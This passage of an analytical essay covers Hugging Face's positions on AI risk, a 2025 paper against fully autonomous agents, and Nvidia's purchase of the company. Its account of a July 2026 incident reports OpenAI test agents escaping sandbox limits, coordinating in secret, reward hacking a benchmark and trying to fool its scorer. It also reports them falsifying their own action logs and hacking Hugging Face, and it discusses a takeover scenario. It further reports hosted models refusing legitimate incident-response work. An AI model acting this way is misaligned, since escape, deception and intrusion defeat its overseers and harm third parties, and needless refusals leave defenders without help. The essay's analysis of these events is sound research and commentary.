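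Hugging Face's 2024 reply names non-consensual intimate imagery as the most serious and pressing risk, and bases its case on research, competition, privacy and the weakness of the alternatives. It does not argue that extinction is unlikely. Kapoor and colleagues mention "speculative AI takeover scenarios" only in a footnote, to exclude them. That is a legitimate limit for a paper about misuse, but anyone who uses their framework to decide whether to publish a very capable model, and adds nothing for takeover, is in effect treating that risk as zero, so the decision relies on unstated scepticism about extinction.

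People who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously need not oppose open weights in general, because they can judge each release by how much it changes that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent can still welcome the release of BLOOM, which is far too weak to contribute to it. They may also think that some releases lower the risk, since researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings, and AISI uses open models for part of its safety research.

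Her main objection would be to releasing models close to the most capable ones. If researchers discover that a model is deceiving its users, the developer can shut it down if it is closed, but copies of an open model will keep running on machines nobody can identify. Closed weights don't guarantee control, however. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems even though OpenAI could still withdraw them.

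A conditional case for openness does not require scepticism about extinction risk from AI. Developers could publish weights by default but withhold a model when tests suggest that it would add serious danger beyond what people can already obtain. Because published weights cannot be recalled, waiting keeps both options open. Delay has drawbacks, especially for researchers and small organisations without access to the best closed models, and it achieves less if a competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime.

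In 2024 Hugging Face supported gating and said that models built for harmful purposes might need different release conditions. It also said that no standard existed for deciding when a model's benefits outweighed its risks. Kapoor and colleagues do not provide one, because their framework measures added risk without weighing it against the benefits. Someone who fears extinction would stop publishing models at a lower level of capability than someone who dismisses that fear, but extinction risk gives neither of them a reason to withhold a model such as a smile detector.

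## Autonomous agents and the July 2026 intrusion

People who oppose open weights mostly fear what criminals might do with a model. An AI agent can also do damage that nobody asked for, because it works out some of its own steps. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli, all then at Hugging Face, argued that developers should not build the most autonomous kind. Seventeen months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems.

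### Five levels of autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues define AI agents as software systems "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". Such a system receives a goal, splits it into smaller tasks and carries them out in settings where the same action may have different results. For example, an agent arranging a meeting might check five calendars, propose a time and start again when someone declines.

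Philosophers usually explain agency through a person's beliefs, desires and reasons for acting. The paper expresses doubt that software has any of these, so it ranks systems by how much control people give them. The examples in the last column are invented and involve a program that handles a company's invoices.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
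| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything | Summarises an invoice for a clerk |
| Router | Which prepared path the program follows | What happens on each path | Sends the invoice to accounts or to complaints |
| Tool call | How to run a function, including its inputs | What the functions do | Looks up the supplier in a database |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Compares records and emails the supplier until the dispute is over |
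| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing | Writes its own program to collect the money |

### From rising risk to a ban

To identify the benefits and risks at each level, Mitchell and colleagues collected product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the claims in them under 14 values. They found that more autonomy could bring both benefits and risks for five values (assistance to users, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability). For the other nine, which include accuracy, privacy, safety, security and truthfulness, they found mainly that the risks grow. An agent with access to a bank account, for instance, can buy things for its owner but can also empty the account.

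Safety is their greatest concern. Actions that each look harmless may be harmful in combination, and an agent might create a process that bypasses a safeguard. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can cause breaches that developers did not foresee.

Rising risk is not enough to justify a ban. Driving becomes more dangerous with speed, and governments respond with speed limits. To conclude that fully autonomous agents should not be built, Mitchell and colleagues must also show that full autonomy offers little that a more limited agent cannot. They find "no clear benefit" in it, but this fits poorly with their finding that agents can become more helpful and efficient as autonomy increases. They would presumably reply that semi-autonomous systems offer most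 of the benefit at a lower risk. That is plausible, but the paper classifies claims about agents and does not measure accidents or benefits at each level of autonomy.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is a strong reason to require human approval for a nuclear launch, but a weaker reason to require it for every routine action, such as processing an invoice.

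Some people who want full autonomy think it would help scientists understand human intelligence or offset human irrationality, and others expect AGI to help end hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply in the paper that if anyone builds AGI, people should always keep some control over it.

It is harder to tell where the top level begins. In the paper's table of levels, any system that creates and executes new code is fully autonomous, which would now include ordinary coding assistants. Elsewhere the paper says that a fully autonomous system does this "beyond predefined constraints". On that definition, a coding assistant that stays inside a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, is only semi-autonomous. Mitchell told All Tech Is Human that SmolAgents, Hugging Face's own software for building agents, uses sandboxes for this reason. The difference between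 the two levels then depends on how well the sandbox contains the system, and OpenAI's agents were also in sandboxes.

### Common ground with safety researchers

Mitchell and colleagues compare the danger of combined actions to "instrumental convergence" and the "paperclip maximizer", two ideas from the literature on existential risk. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same means, such as money, computing power or freedom from interference. The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary machine that pursues the harmless goal of making paperclips until it has used up everything people need to live.

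The recommendations are also similar. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn that unchecked agency could lead to anything from criminal misuse to an irreversible loss of human control. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a "red line" that an international group of scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI system could improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and help. Mitchell and colleagues call for reliable ways to override agents and methods to verify that agents cannot escape the limits people set. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* cites their paper right after Anthropic's safety policy, which treats even low-level autonomous abilities as a sign of significantly higher risk.

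Mitchell and colleagues mostly write about people *ceding* control, while safety researchers also worry about systems *taking* control that nobody gave them. People can decide not to cede control, but if a system can take it, the system's developers also need to detect this and stop it.

An emptied bank account or a botched robotic operation would be reason enough for caution about full autonomy, so the case against it doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. This may explain how four people associated with rejecting extinction warnings, or at least with the company best known for rejecting them, reached a conclusion Bengio could largely accept.

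Soon after the paper appeared, the Chinese startup Butterfly Effect released an agent called Manus and advertised it as fully autonomous. Mitchell told All Tech Is Human that Manus was an example of what had worried her. In *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology podcast recorded before the intrusion became public, she said developers were not dealing seriously with the lack of "corresponding advancements in security and privacy".

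### How the intrusion unfolded

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can exploit software flaws. For each task, an agent must break into a program in a specified way and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It had trained this model to be persistent and to work in groups. Other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which is sold to the public.

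| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | During training, agents look for ways round limits on internet access and leave notes for one another; some get online |
| 26 June–5 July | Agents taking ExploitGym gain control of an internal service, which OpenAI takes offline after it fails |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, and get into its production systems from 11 July |
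| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the internal research model |

OpenAI published most of these dates in a technical report in August, which also lists the warnings the company missed. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and they decided they didn't have to stop it. After the internal service failed, OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests. The agents found another way out within about a day.

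Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the report's main points that OpenAI was unaware of the attack. The day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI took another three days to discover that its agents might be the intruders.

Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of them failed. The two companies give different start dates for the attack because Hugging Face counts from the first attempts, while OpenAI counts from when the agents got inside.

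The agents ran their own code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. They obtained passwords and other credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories, and gained administrator access to one cluster of machines. They also changed some private code, but the change never reached users. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no tampering with public models, datasets or applications, but was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. OpenAI said its models had broken into four accounts on four public services in all.

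### What the agents were after

Early reports said that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent parts of six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents wrote and did.

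They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. Within a few hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they believed, apparently wrongly, that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so they could fool it, though some looked for solutions to their own tasks.

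Agents joined in even though they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small trials of this in about 7 per cent of the records. Greenblatt (2026), summarising *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" because they were trying to mislead the scorer. However, a falsified record would also mislead a human reader.

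The agents also showed some restraint. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that whenever the agents gave a cloud service a destructive command, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Forlini reports this as the detail he kept returning to.

METR's inquiry had several limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. The inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The intruding agents' actions are better established than their motives, because Hugging Face has its own logs, while the evidence about motives comes from text that the models wrote, which does not always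 reflect what caused an action.

### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion through software that uses a language model to flag suspicious events. It then wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant giving a model many real attack commands. The first hosted models it tried blocked the requests because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and reports that they refused much of the work.

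The company therefore ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines. It says this took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. Delangue later said in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that Hugging Face had used Nvidia's improved version of the Chinese model, but the disclosure names Z.ai's own release.

Because of this, Hugging Face advised organisations to choose a capable model and prepare it on their own machines before an attack. "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," it added. Delangue went further on CBS, saying that open models were the only way for defenders to protect themselves. In a post quoted in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Thomas Wolf said that defenders needed access to nearly the best tools within hours or even minutes.

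The refusals support the general case that open models help defenders, but they equally support a narrower remedy. AI companies could verify security teams before an emergency and give them less restricted versions of hosted models. That would address the complaint about refusals without giving everyone the same abilities. It would not keep sensitive data in-house, though, and doing so is the better reason to use open weights here. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* attributes the limits on American models to the Trump administration, which had made them a condition of release, so the refusals were partly a result of government policy.

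The disclosure describes GLM-5.2 as a tool for analysing the attack, not for stopping it. METR found that activity fell sharply on 12 July because many agents' runs ended then, for reasons it could not establish. Delangue's statement that his company "defended" itself with an open model is therefore true mainly of the investigation and repairs.

### Engineering mistake, negligence or loss of control

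Delangue treated the intrusion as an engineering failure. He told CBS that "engineers can make mistakes sometimes" and compared the agents to a dishwasher. People let a dishwasher heat the water, clean and dry without checking each step, but they have a problem if they put in the wrong product or the machine leaks.

The reassuring comparison to a dishwasher leaves out what made this attack unusual. Engineers decide every step of a dishwasher's programme in advance, so it has no autonomy on Mitchell's scale and cannot respond to an obstacle by breaking into another system. Delangue himself called the attack unprecedented and "quite autonomous" in the same interview. He also called for companies to publish what their engineers had instructed agents to do and what the agents then did, so that others could judge whether a person, the system or the AI was at fault. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls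 for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he had asked OpenAI to release the details and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the word "rogue". In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she said that OpenAI trained agents to attack computers and to collaborate, put them in an insecure environment, and then acted surprised. She argues that talk of autonomy or intention lets the company avoid blame and advertise its models as unstoppable, when "they just didn't do the basics", a remark the AI Now Institute also published. She added that a researcher whose homemade computer worm escaped onto the internet would be in serious trouble.

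Others made parts of the same argument. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that it was "a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) wrote in October that the agents were "not properly restricted" and had followed a logical path to an outside server. He rejects the words "cheating" and "hacking", but that position is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that agents knew the attack was outside their task.

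Khlaaf's case is strong, although two of her details need correcting. She said OpenAI had set an impossible task to see what would happen, but METR found that the impossible tasks were an accident. She also said nobody was monitoring the agents, but OpenAI's monitoring produced alerts in June and early July, and staff looked into them. This makes the company look worse, because it continued despite the warnings.

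Casey Newton and Helen Toner think the loss of control was real. Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, rejects both the idea that it was a marketing stunt and the argument that software without intentions is nothing to worry about. He writes that a company will not care whether an AI system is sentient while the system is stealing its data. He accepts that AI companies are responsible for their models, but adds that the best models "are not fully under the control of their makers".

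In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) calls it an open secret that AI developers had long expected something like this. She directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board. She writes that the best scientists and engineers "still don't know how to prevent it". Her main complaint is that governments check models before release but ignore how companies use them internally.

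Mitchell and Pistilli do not appear to have commented publicly on the intrusion. Their 2025 paper gives some support to both sides. Like Khlaaf, it attributes danger to people's choices about how much control to hand over. It also raises the question of whether an agent might create a process that overrides a safeguard, which is very close to what happened. A ban on fully autonomous agents might not have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI had set limits for these agents, making them nominally semi-autonomous. Ways to verify that agents cannot override their limits, which the paper also recommends, would have been more useful.

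### Whether responsibility and loss of control exclude each other

Suppose a man leaves his gate open, and his large dog gets out and bites a neighbour. He did not want this and could not stop the dog once it was in the street. It would be odd to deny that he had lost control of the dog, or that he is responsible because he failed to shut the gate.

OpenAI's position was similar. Its staff did not tell the agents to attack Hugging Face and could not have stopped the attack while they were unaware of it. But they had chosen the training, the weakened safeguards and the sandbox, and had seen agents escape before. Khlaaf's comparison with Chernobyl supports describing the intrusion as both negligence and a loss of control. She used it to show, correctly, that a technology can run out of control through negligence without being intelligent, but the operators at Chernobyl had still lost control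 of the reactor.

Toner's and Khlaaf's accounts would be incompatible only if nobody could have foreseen the loss of control, because then OpenAI might have a good excuse. If Toner is right that developers had expected such an incident for years, OpenAI does not have that excuse, and Khlaaf's charge of negligence becomes stronger.

In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says the system had "not gone rogue" because it did what OpenAI asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what the developer intended rather than malicious goals. Breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. The two men agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about whether to call the system "rogue".

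A more important disagreement is about prevention. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI should probably have found a way to cut the test environment off from the rest of the world. That would very likely have protected Hugging Face, so Toner's statement that nobody knows how to prevent such an incident is too strong if it refers to this attack. The statement is more convincing if it refers to the tendency behind the attack, which researchers call reward hacking: a model gets a good score by a route its developers did not intend. Researchers have no reliable way to train this tendency out.

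Isolation also works only for agents that don't need access to outside systems. A hacking test can run on disconnected machines, but an agent that books flights or answers customers' emails cannot. For those agents, developers need models that reliably stay within limits, monitoring that catches violations, or less autonomy. OpenAI says the monitoring in its public products would have classified the attack as unsafe. That may be true, but detecting a danger only helps if someone acts on it, and in June OpenAI's staff had an alert and let the run continue.

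### What the intrusion implies about extinction

Some parts of the usual argument for extinction risk fit the events of July much better than others.

| Part of the argument | Evidence from the intrusion |
|---|---|
| The system pursues something its developers did not intend | Yes; agents sought a passing score by forbidden means |
| It gets past the limits people set | Yes, and again after OpenAI had repaired an earlier weakness |
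| People fail to notice | Yes; agents were online for about 12 days before OpenAI linked them to the attack |
| It resists being shut down | Not reported when OpenAI shut the models down |
| People cannot stop it | No; OpenAI had stopped the internal research model by 25 July |
| It can kill or permanently dominate humanity | No evidence |

In *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the future of AI, said in July that the models never gave up the goal OpenAI had set. He said a greater worry would be a model that pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another, but he saw no sign of that. METR later reported the attempts to falsify records, which bring the case somewhat closer to his worry. Nolan adds that a model that copied itself to machines where nobody could find it would be a much more serious loss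 of control.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) judged the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In the earlier cases, single agents had altered a test or read an answer file. In this one, more than a thousand agents had cooperated for days, and some had risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. She thought that after another jump of this size, agents might try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and would probably be capable of it within six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, while the company gave them more of its work and governments came to depend on them.

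Khlaaf replied that the investigators had speculated from too little information. Cotra's figure is also easy to misread as a probability, when it is an impression of a distance that nobody has a scale to measure. Her scenario requires several further steps. If four remained and each had a 50 per cent chance, the scenario's probability would be about 6 per cent; at 80 per cent each, it would be about 41 per cent. The intrusion is evidence mainly about the early steps, and there is no comparable evidence about the later ones, on which the result heavily depends.

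The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI had removed safeguards, trained one of the models for persistence, and told the agents to hack. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The damage may have been limited only because the agents had no need to destroy anything, and agents with the same access and a different goal could have done much more harm.

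The intrusion proved wrong any sceptic who thought that AI systems would not break out of the limits their developers set, or that developers would quickly notice if they did. It gives a sceptic who doubts that any AI system could overpower humanity much less reason to change her mind.

Toner suggests that companies regularly run their existing pre-release safety tests on their best internal models, perhaps every three months. This would produce better evidence than a single incident can. If the tests recorded how often agents tried to exceed their limits and how long people took to notice, regulators could see whether control was improving as the models became more capable.

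## Concentration of power as the main risk, and the sale to Nvidia

Delangue thinks the main danger of AI is that a few companies will control it. At a WIRED event in Miami on 5 November 2026, he put the chance that AI will cause human extinction close to zero, according to *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网). He said the greater risk came from a handful of companies developing the most advanced models in secret. Earlier that year he had told the *Financial Times* that concentration of power was "in my opinion, the biggest risk in AI", a remark quoted by Betaworks, one of Hugging Face's investors. Between these two statements, he agreed to sell Hugging Face to Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips.

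### The argument and its premises

In June 2026 Delangue said that keeping models behind closed doors creates an "asymmetry of power", and that competition from open models makes the world safer. In Miami he added that developers who can build, inspect and improve models in public keep one another in check. His argument has four premises:

1. A few companies hold the most capable models, along with most of the computing power and wealth.
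2. These companies could use that position to dominate everyone else, which is a greater danger than extinction.
3. Open models spread power more widely.
4. Open models do less harm, for instance through misuse, than concentration would.

The first premise is weaker for models than for chips. Delangue himself has noticed that companies often start with a closed model and later switch to an open one to save money. Betaworks reports that open-weight models' share of the text processed in commercial use rose from 28 to 62 per cent in two months, though such a sudden jump may reflect only part of the market. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the Hub in August. A customer who dislikes one developer's model therefore has alternatives, including some from another country.

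The second premise assumes that AI is, or soon will be, extremely powerful, since a monopoly on a mediocre tool would not let anyone dominate the world. So Delangue can't dismiss extinction by arguing that AI is weak. He needs a reason to think that AI could make a few companies dangerously powerful but could not escape their control. The intrusion of July 2026 supports his concern about concentrated power, because the agents came from a closed laboratory and most ran on a model that outsiders had never seen. But it also counts against the assumption that companies can keep AI under control, because OpenAI had lost control of the agents.

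### Open weights and the demand for chips

The third premise is true of the models themselves. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them even if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt. But the download does not include the chips needed to run the model, and it often leaves out the data needed to rebuild it. BigScience could train BLOOM only because a French public body gave it time on a supercomputer.

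Free models can even strengthen the company that sells the chips. In a hypothetical example, a business pays $100 a month for a closed model, of which $40 covers computing and $60 goes to the developer. If the business switches to a free model of the same quality and spends the whole $100 on computing, the developer loses its power over the business, but the chip maker and the data centre share $100 instead of $40.

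Nvidia's strategy fits this example. *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on what Nvidia's open-source power grab really means* (2026), a CNBC segment from March, says Nvidia gives away software and earns money from the hardware it runs on. *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports Huang saying that open models already drive half of Nvidia's business. According to Huang, Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the Hub, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets.

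Open weights reduce the power of companies that sell access to models, but not necessarily of those that sell computing. According to 新浪网, Delangue presented open weights as a way to stop a few firms from monopolising talent, computing power and AI's abilities. The argument supports his claim about AI's abilities, but not his claims about talent and computing power.

### Where the ethics researchers differ

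Hugging Face's ethics researchers also object to concentrated power, but mainly because it harms people outside the industry. Mitchell wants affected communities to help choose the goals of AI research, and Luccioni worries about companies taking artists' work without asking and about emissions that affect everyone.

Delangue judges how concentrated power is mostly by counting developers. If a thousand firms download an open model that ranks job applicants, control over the model is spread widely, but the applicants may be no better off than if all thousand had bought it from one supplier. The workers who label training data may be no better off either, because a small company can underpay them as easily as a large one. Applicants and workers need legal rights and a say in how companies use the software, which open weights do not give them.

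The two sides disagree most about growth. Delangue wants to increase users from 18 million to more than 100 million, according to 虎嗅网. To him, that would give more people a share in AI. Luccioni and her coauthors, who have written about rebound effects, would ask how much more electricity those users would consume and whether more efficient models could offset it.

They still agree on openness because both want outsiders to be able to inspect models. But checking a model for discrimination or for data used without consent often requires the training data, which developers publish less and less. Someone who mainly wants more companies to build products can accept the weights alone.

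### Concentrated power as an existential risk

Some AI safety researchers count extreme concentration of power as an existential risk in the broad sense, because a small group might take control permanently. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI systems did all the work of these people, a ruling group would no longer need their cooperation, and its subjects would lose one of their main protections.

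Delangue's near-zero estimate, as reported, concerns only extinction. If he thinks a few companies could gain lasting control over everyone else, he accepts an existential risk in the broad sense, whatever he calls it. His position is then closer to that of some safety researchers than his estimate alone would indicate.

They may still disagree about the remedy, because adding developers reduces each one's power but increases the chance that something goes wrong at one of them. If each developer of a dangerous system had an independent 1 per cent chance of losing control of it in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be about 3 per cent with three developers and 63 per cent with a hundred. This is no reason to restrict models too weak to cause a catastrophe. For stronger ones, a government could limit companies' power through measures such as outside audits, competition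 law or publicly owned computing, without letting everyone download the weights.

### The terms of the sale

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. Estrada calculates that this is about 86 times the company's yearly revenue, and concludes that Nvidia is paying more for the company's position in open-source AI than for its current business. The price comes to about $718 for each of the 18 million users, who each bring in about $8 a year.

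Zeus Kerravala, an analyst at ZK Research, calls the Hub "the most upstream position in the AI stack" because developers choose a model before they choose a cloud service or a chip. Nvidia could influence the later choices by influencing the first one.

In his announcement, Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to the whole industry. The promise is broad but leaves Nvidia considerable freedom.

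| Promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Developers will choose their own models, frameworks, clouds and chips | Which options the site shows first or selects by default |
| Nvidia's computing "will not be required" | Whether it will be cheaper or easier to use than rivals' |
| The Hub will support open models from every builder | Who decides which models break the content policy |
| Hugging Face will keep supporting other companies' chips | How many engineers will work on this, and how soon new chips will be supported |

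The announcement sets no duration for the promises and names no outside body to enforce them. It also does not mention what Nvidia may do with data about how customers use competitors' products. The sale contract may contain more terms, but the public has not seen them and so cannot rely on them.

According to 虎嗅网, the technology news site The Register argued that regulators should block the purchase. The Register compared Nvidia to a car maker buying both the main distributor of fuel and the main system for training mechanics. The fear is that Nvidia would quietly favour its own products, for instance with subsidised computing or better documentation, rather than exclude its rivals.

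The comparison exaggerates Nvidia's hold over the models. Fuel is gone once a driver has burned it, whereas anyone can copy an open model to another site if its licence allows. The mechanics are a better comparison, because developers have learned Hugging Face's Transformers library and built their products around it. They could move the files in a few days, but replacing the software and changing their habits would take much longer. Kerravala advises business customers to make sure their systems can also run on other companies' chips.

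Before the sale, several of Nvidia's rivals owned part of Hugging Face. The chip makers AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026), and Briefly's *AI bubble is actually an LLM bubble, Hugging Face CEO says* adds Google, Amazon and IBM. Each had reason to object if Hugging Face favoured another's products. The purchase buys them out, replacing a practical safeguard of neutrality with promises.

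### The investment Hugging Face declined

In late 2025 Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia that would have valued it at $7 billion, because it wanted to stay independent. Artificial Studio (2026), a software company's blog, attributes this to the *Financial Times*. The investment would have given Nvidia a stake of roughly 7 per cent. Less than a year later Hugging Face agreed to sell Nvidia all of its shares at a valuation 85 per cent higher.

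Delangue explained the sale on CNBC, saying that open-source AI had reached a turning point over the summer and that his company needed more resources, scale and visibility than it could generate alone. He approached Huang himself. According to 虎嗅网, Huang said that he would have preferred Hugging Face to stay independent, but that there were other bidders. SiliconANGLE reports that Salesforce was one of the companies that wanted to buy it.

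This explains why Hugging Face wanted money, but not why it had to give up its independence to get it. The company said it was close to profitability, and Nvidia had recently been willing to invest for a small stake. Perhaps Delangue feared that closed laboratories would outspend an independent Hugging Face, and saw Nvidia as the only ally large enough to oppose them. That would fit his concern about who controls the models, but it is hard to reconcile with his concern about who controls computing power, which he also raised in Miami two months after the sale was announced.

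The sale is also part of a wider consolidation. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* lists Nvidia's $20 billion agreement with the chip maker Groq and its $6 billion agreement with Poolside, which builds open-weight models. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, for $7.5 billion. Open models may be multiplying while fewer companies own the businesses developers use to find and run them.

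### Regulators and Huang's resignation

The sale needs regulators' approval, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. On 28 October Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt its rivals. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry. The inquiry does not mean the department will oppose the deal.

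The Justice Department was already investigating how Nvidia sells chips and whether it pressured buyers, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia also faces a competition investigation in France. The department declined to comment on the Hugging Face inquiry, but said it would continue to prioritise advancing "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. It may therefore weigh the risk to competition against a wish to help American AI companies grow.

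Regulators could approve the sale on conditions that make Huang's promises binding. For example, they could require Nvidia to keep data about rivals' customers away from its sales staff and to publish how the Hub ranks models. They could also record how long Transformers takes to support each new chip from Nvidia and from AMD, before and after the sale. If the gap between the two companies' chips widened, that would be evidence of favouritism that customers could not easily collect themselves.

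Such conditions became more important in November, when Huang, who had made the neutrality promises, suddenly resigned. Delangue called it a truly sad day and promised to keep fighting for open-source AI, according to Goodtech's *« Nous continuerons à nous battre pour l'IA open source »*. Begeek's *Hugging Face au cœur des incertitudes autour de Nvidia* (2026) says the change of leadership casts doubt on Nvidia's future commitments.

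### Hugging Face's own interests

Critics who discount AI laboratories' warnings because the laboratories profit from them should also discount Hugging Face's reassurance, because Hugging Face would lose business if governments restricted open weights for fear of extinction. It gains when people believe that extinction is improbable, closed laboratories are the danger and open models are the remedy. Nvidia has a similar interest, since it sells more chips if nobody slows down AI. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that Huang told CBS in September that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero, weeks after he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control.

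Delangue could still be right, but all this makes his estimate weak evidence. Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real might expect the head of such a company to dismiss it with 80 per cent probability if it is real and 90 per cent if it is not. Hearing him dismiss it should then lower her estimate only to about 4.5 per cent. His reasons could persuade her to lower it further, but the reported remarks from Miami give reasons to fear concentration of power without giving any to rule out extinction.

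The sale also gives the staff a more direct interest. 虎嗅网 reports that $1 billion is set aside for Hugging Face employees who join Nvidia. Shared equally among about 250 people, that would be $4 million each. Any ethics researchers among them would have a financial reason to avoid a quarrel with their new employer, even if it never influenced what they wrote.

Their work already concerns Nvidia's business. The paper on rebound effects cites Nvidia's growing chip sales, and AI Energy Score can give poor ratings to models that Nvidia publishes. Mitchell also knows from Google what can happen when a large company dislikes its ethics researchers' findings. Nvidia could reduce the conflict by guaranteeing in writing that the researchers may publish without its approval, but Huang's announcement doesn't include that guarantee.

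## Hugging Face's case to United States policymakers

Hugging Face has argued for openness in many papers to the US government. Its list of policy papers from June 2022 to March 2026 includes 18 comments to federal agencies and four submissions to Congress. These documents are milder than the interviews its staff gave, and they barely discuss the dispute over extinction risk from AI.

The list omits Mitchell's remarks to House Democrats in July 2023 and her testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. Tech Policy Press lists her among the Senate witnesses as a former Google researcher. Her testimony is therefore better evidence of her own views than of Hugging Face's, although she mentions her job there.

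### Documentation and public money

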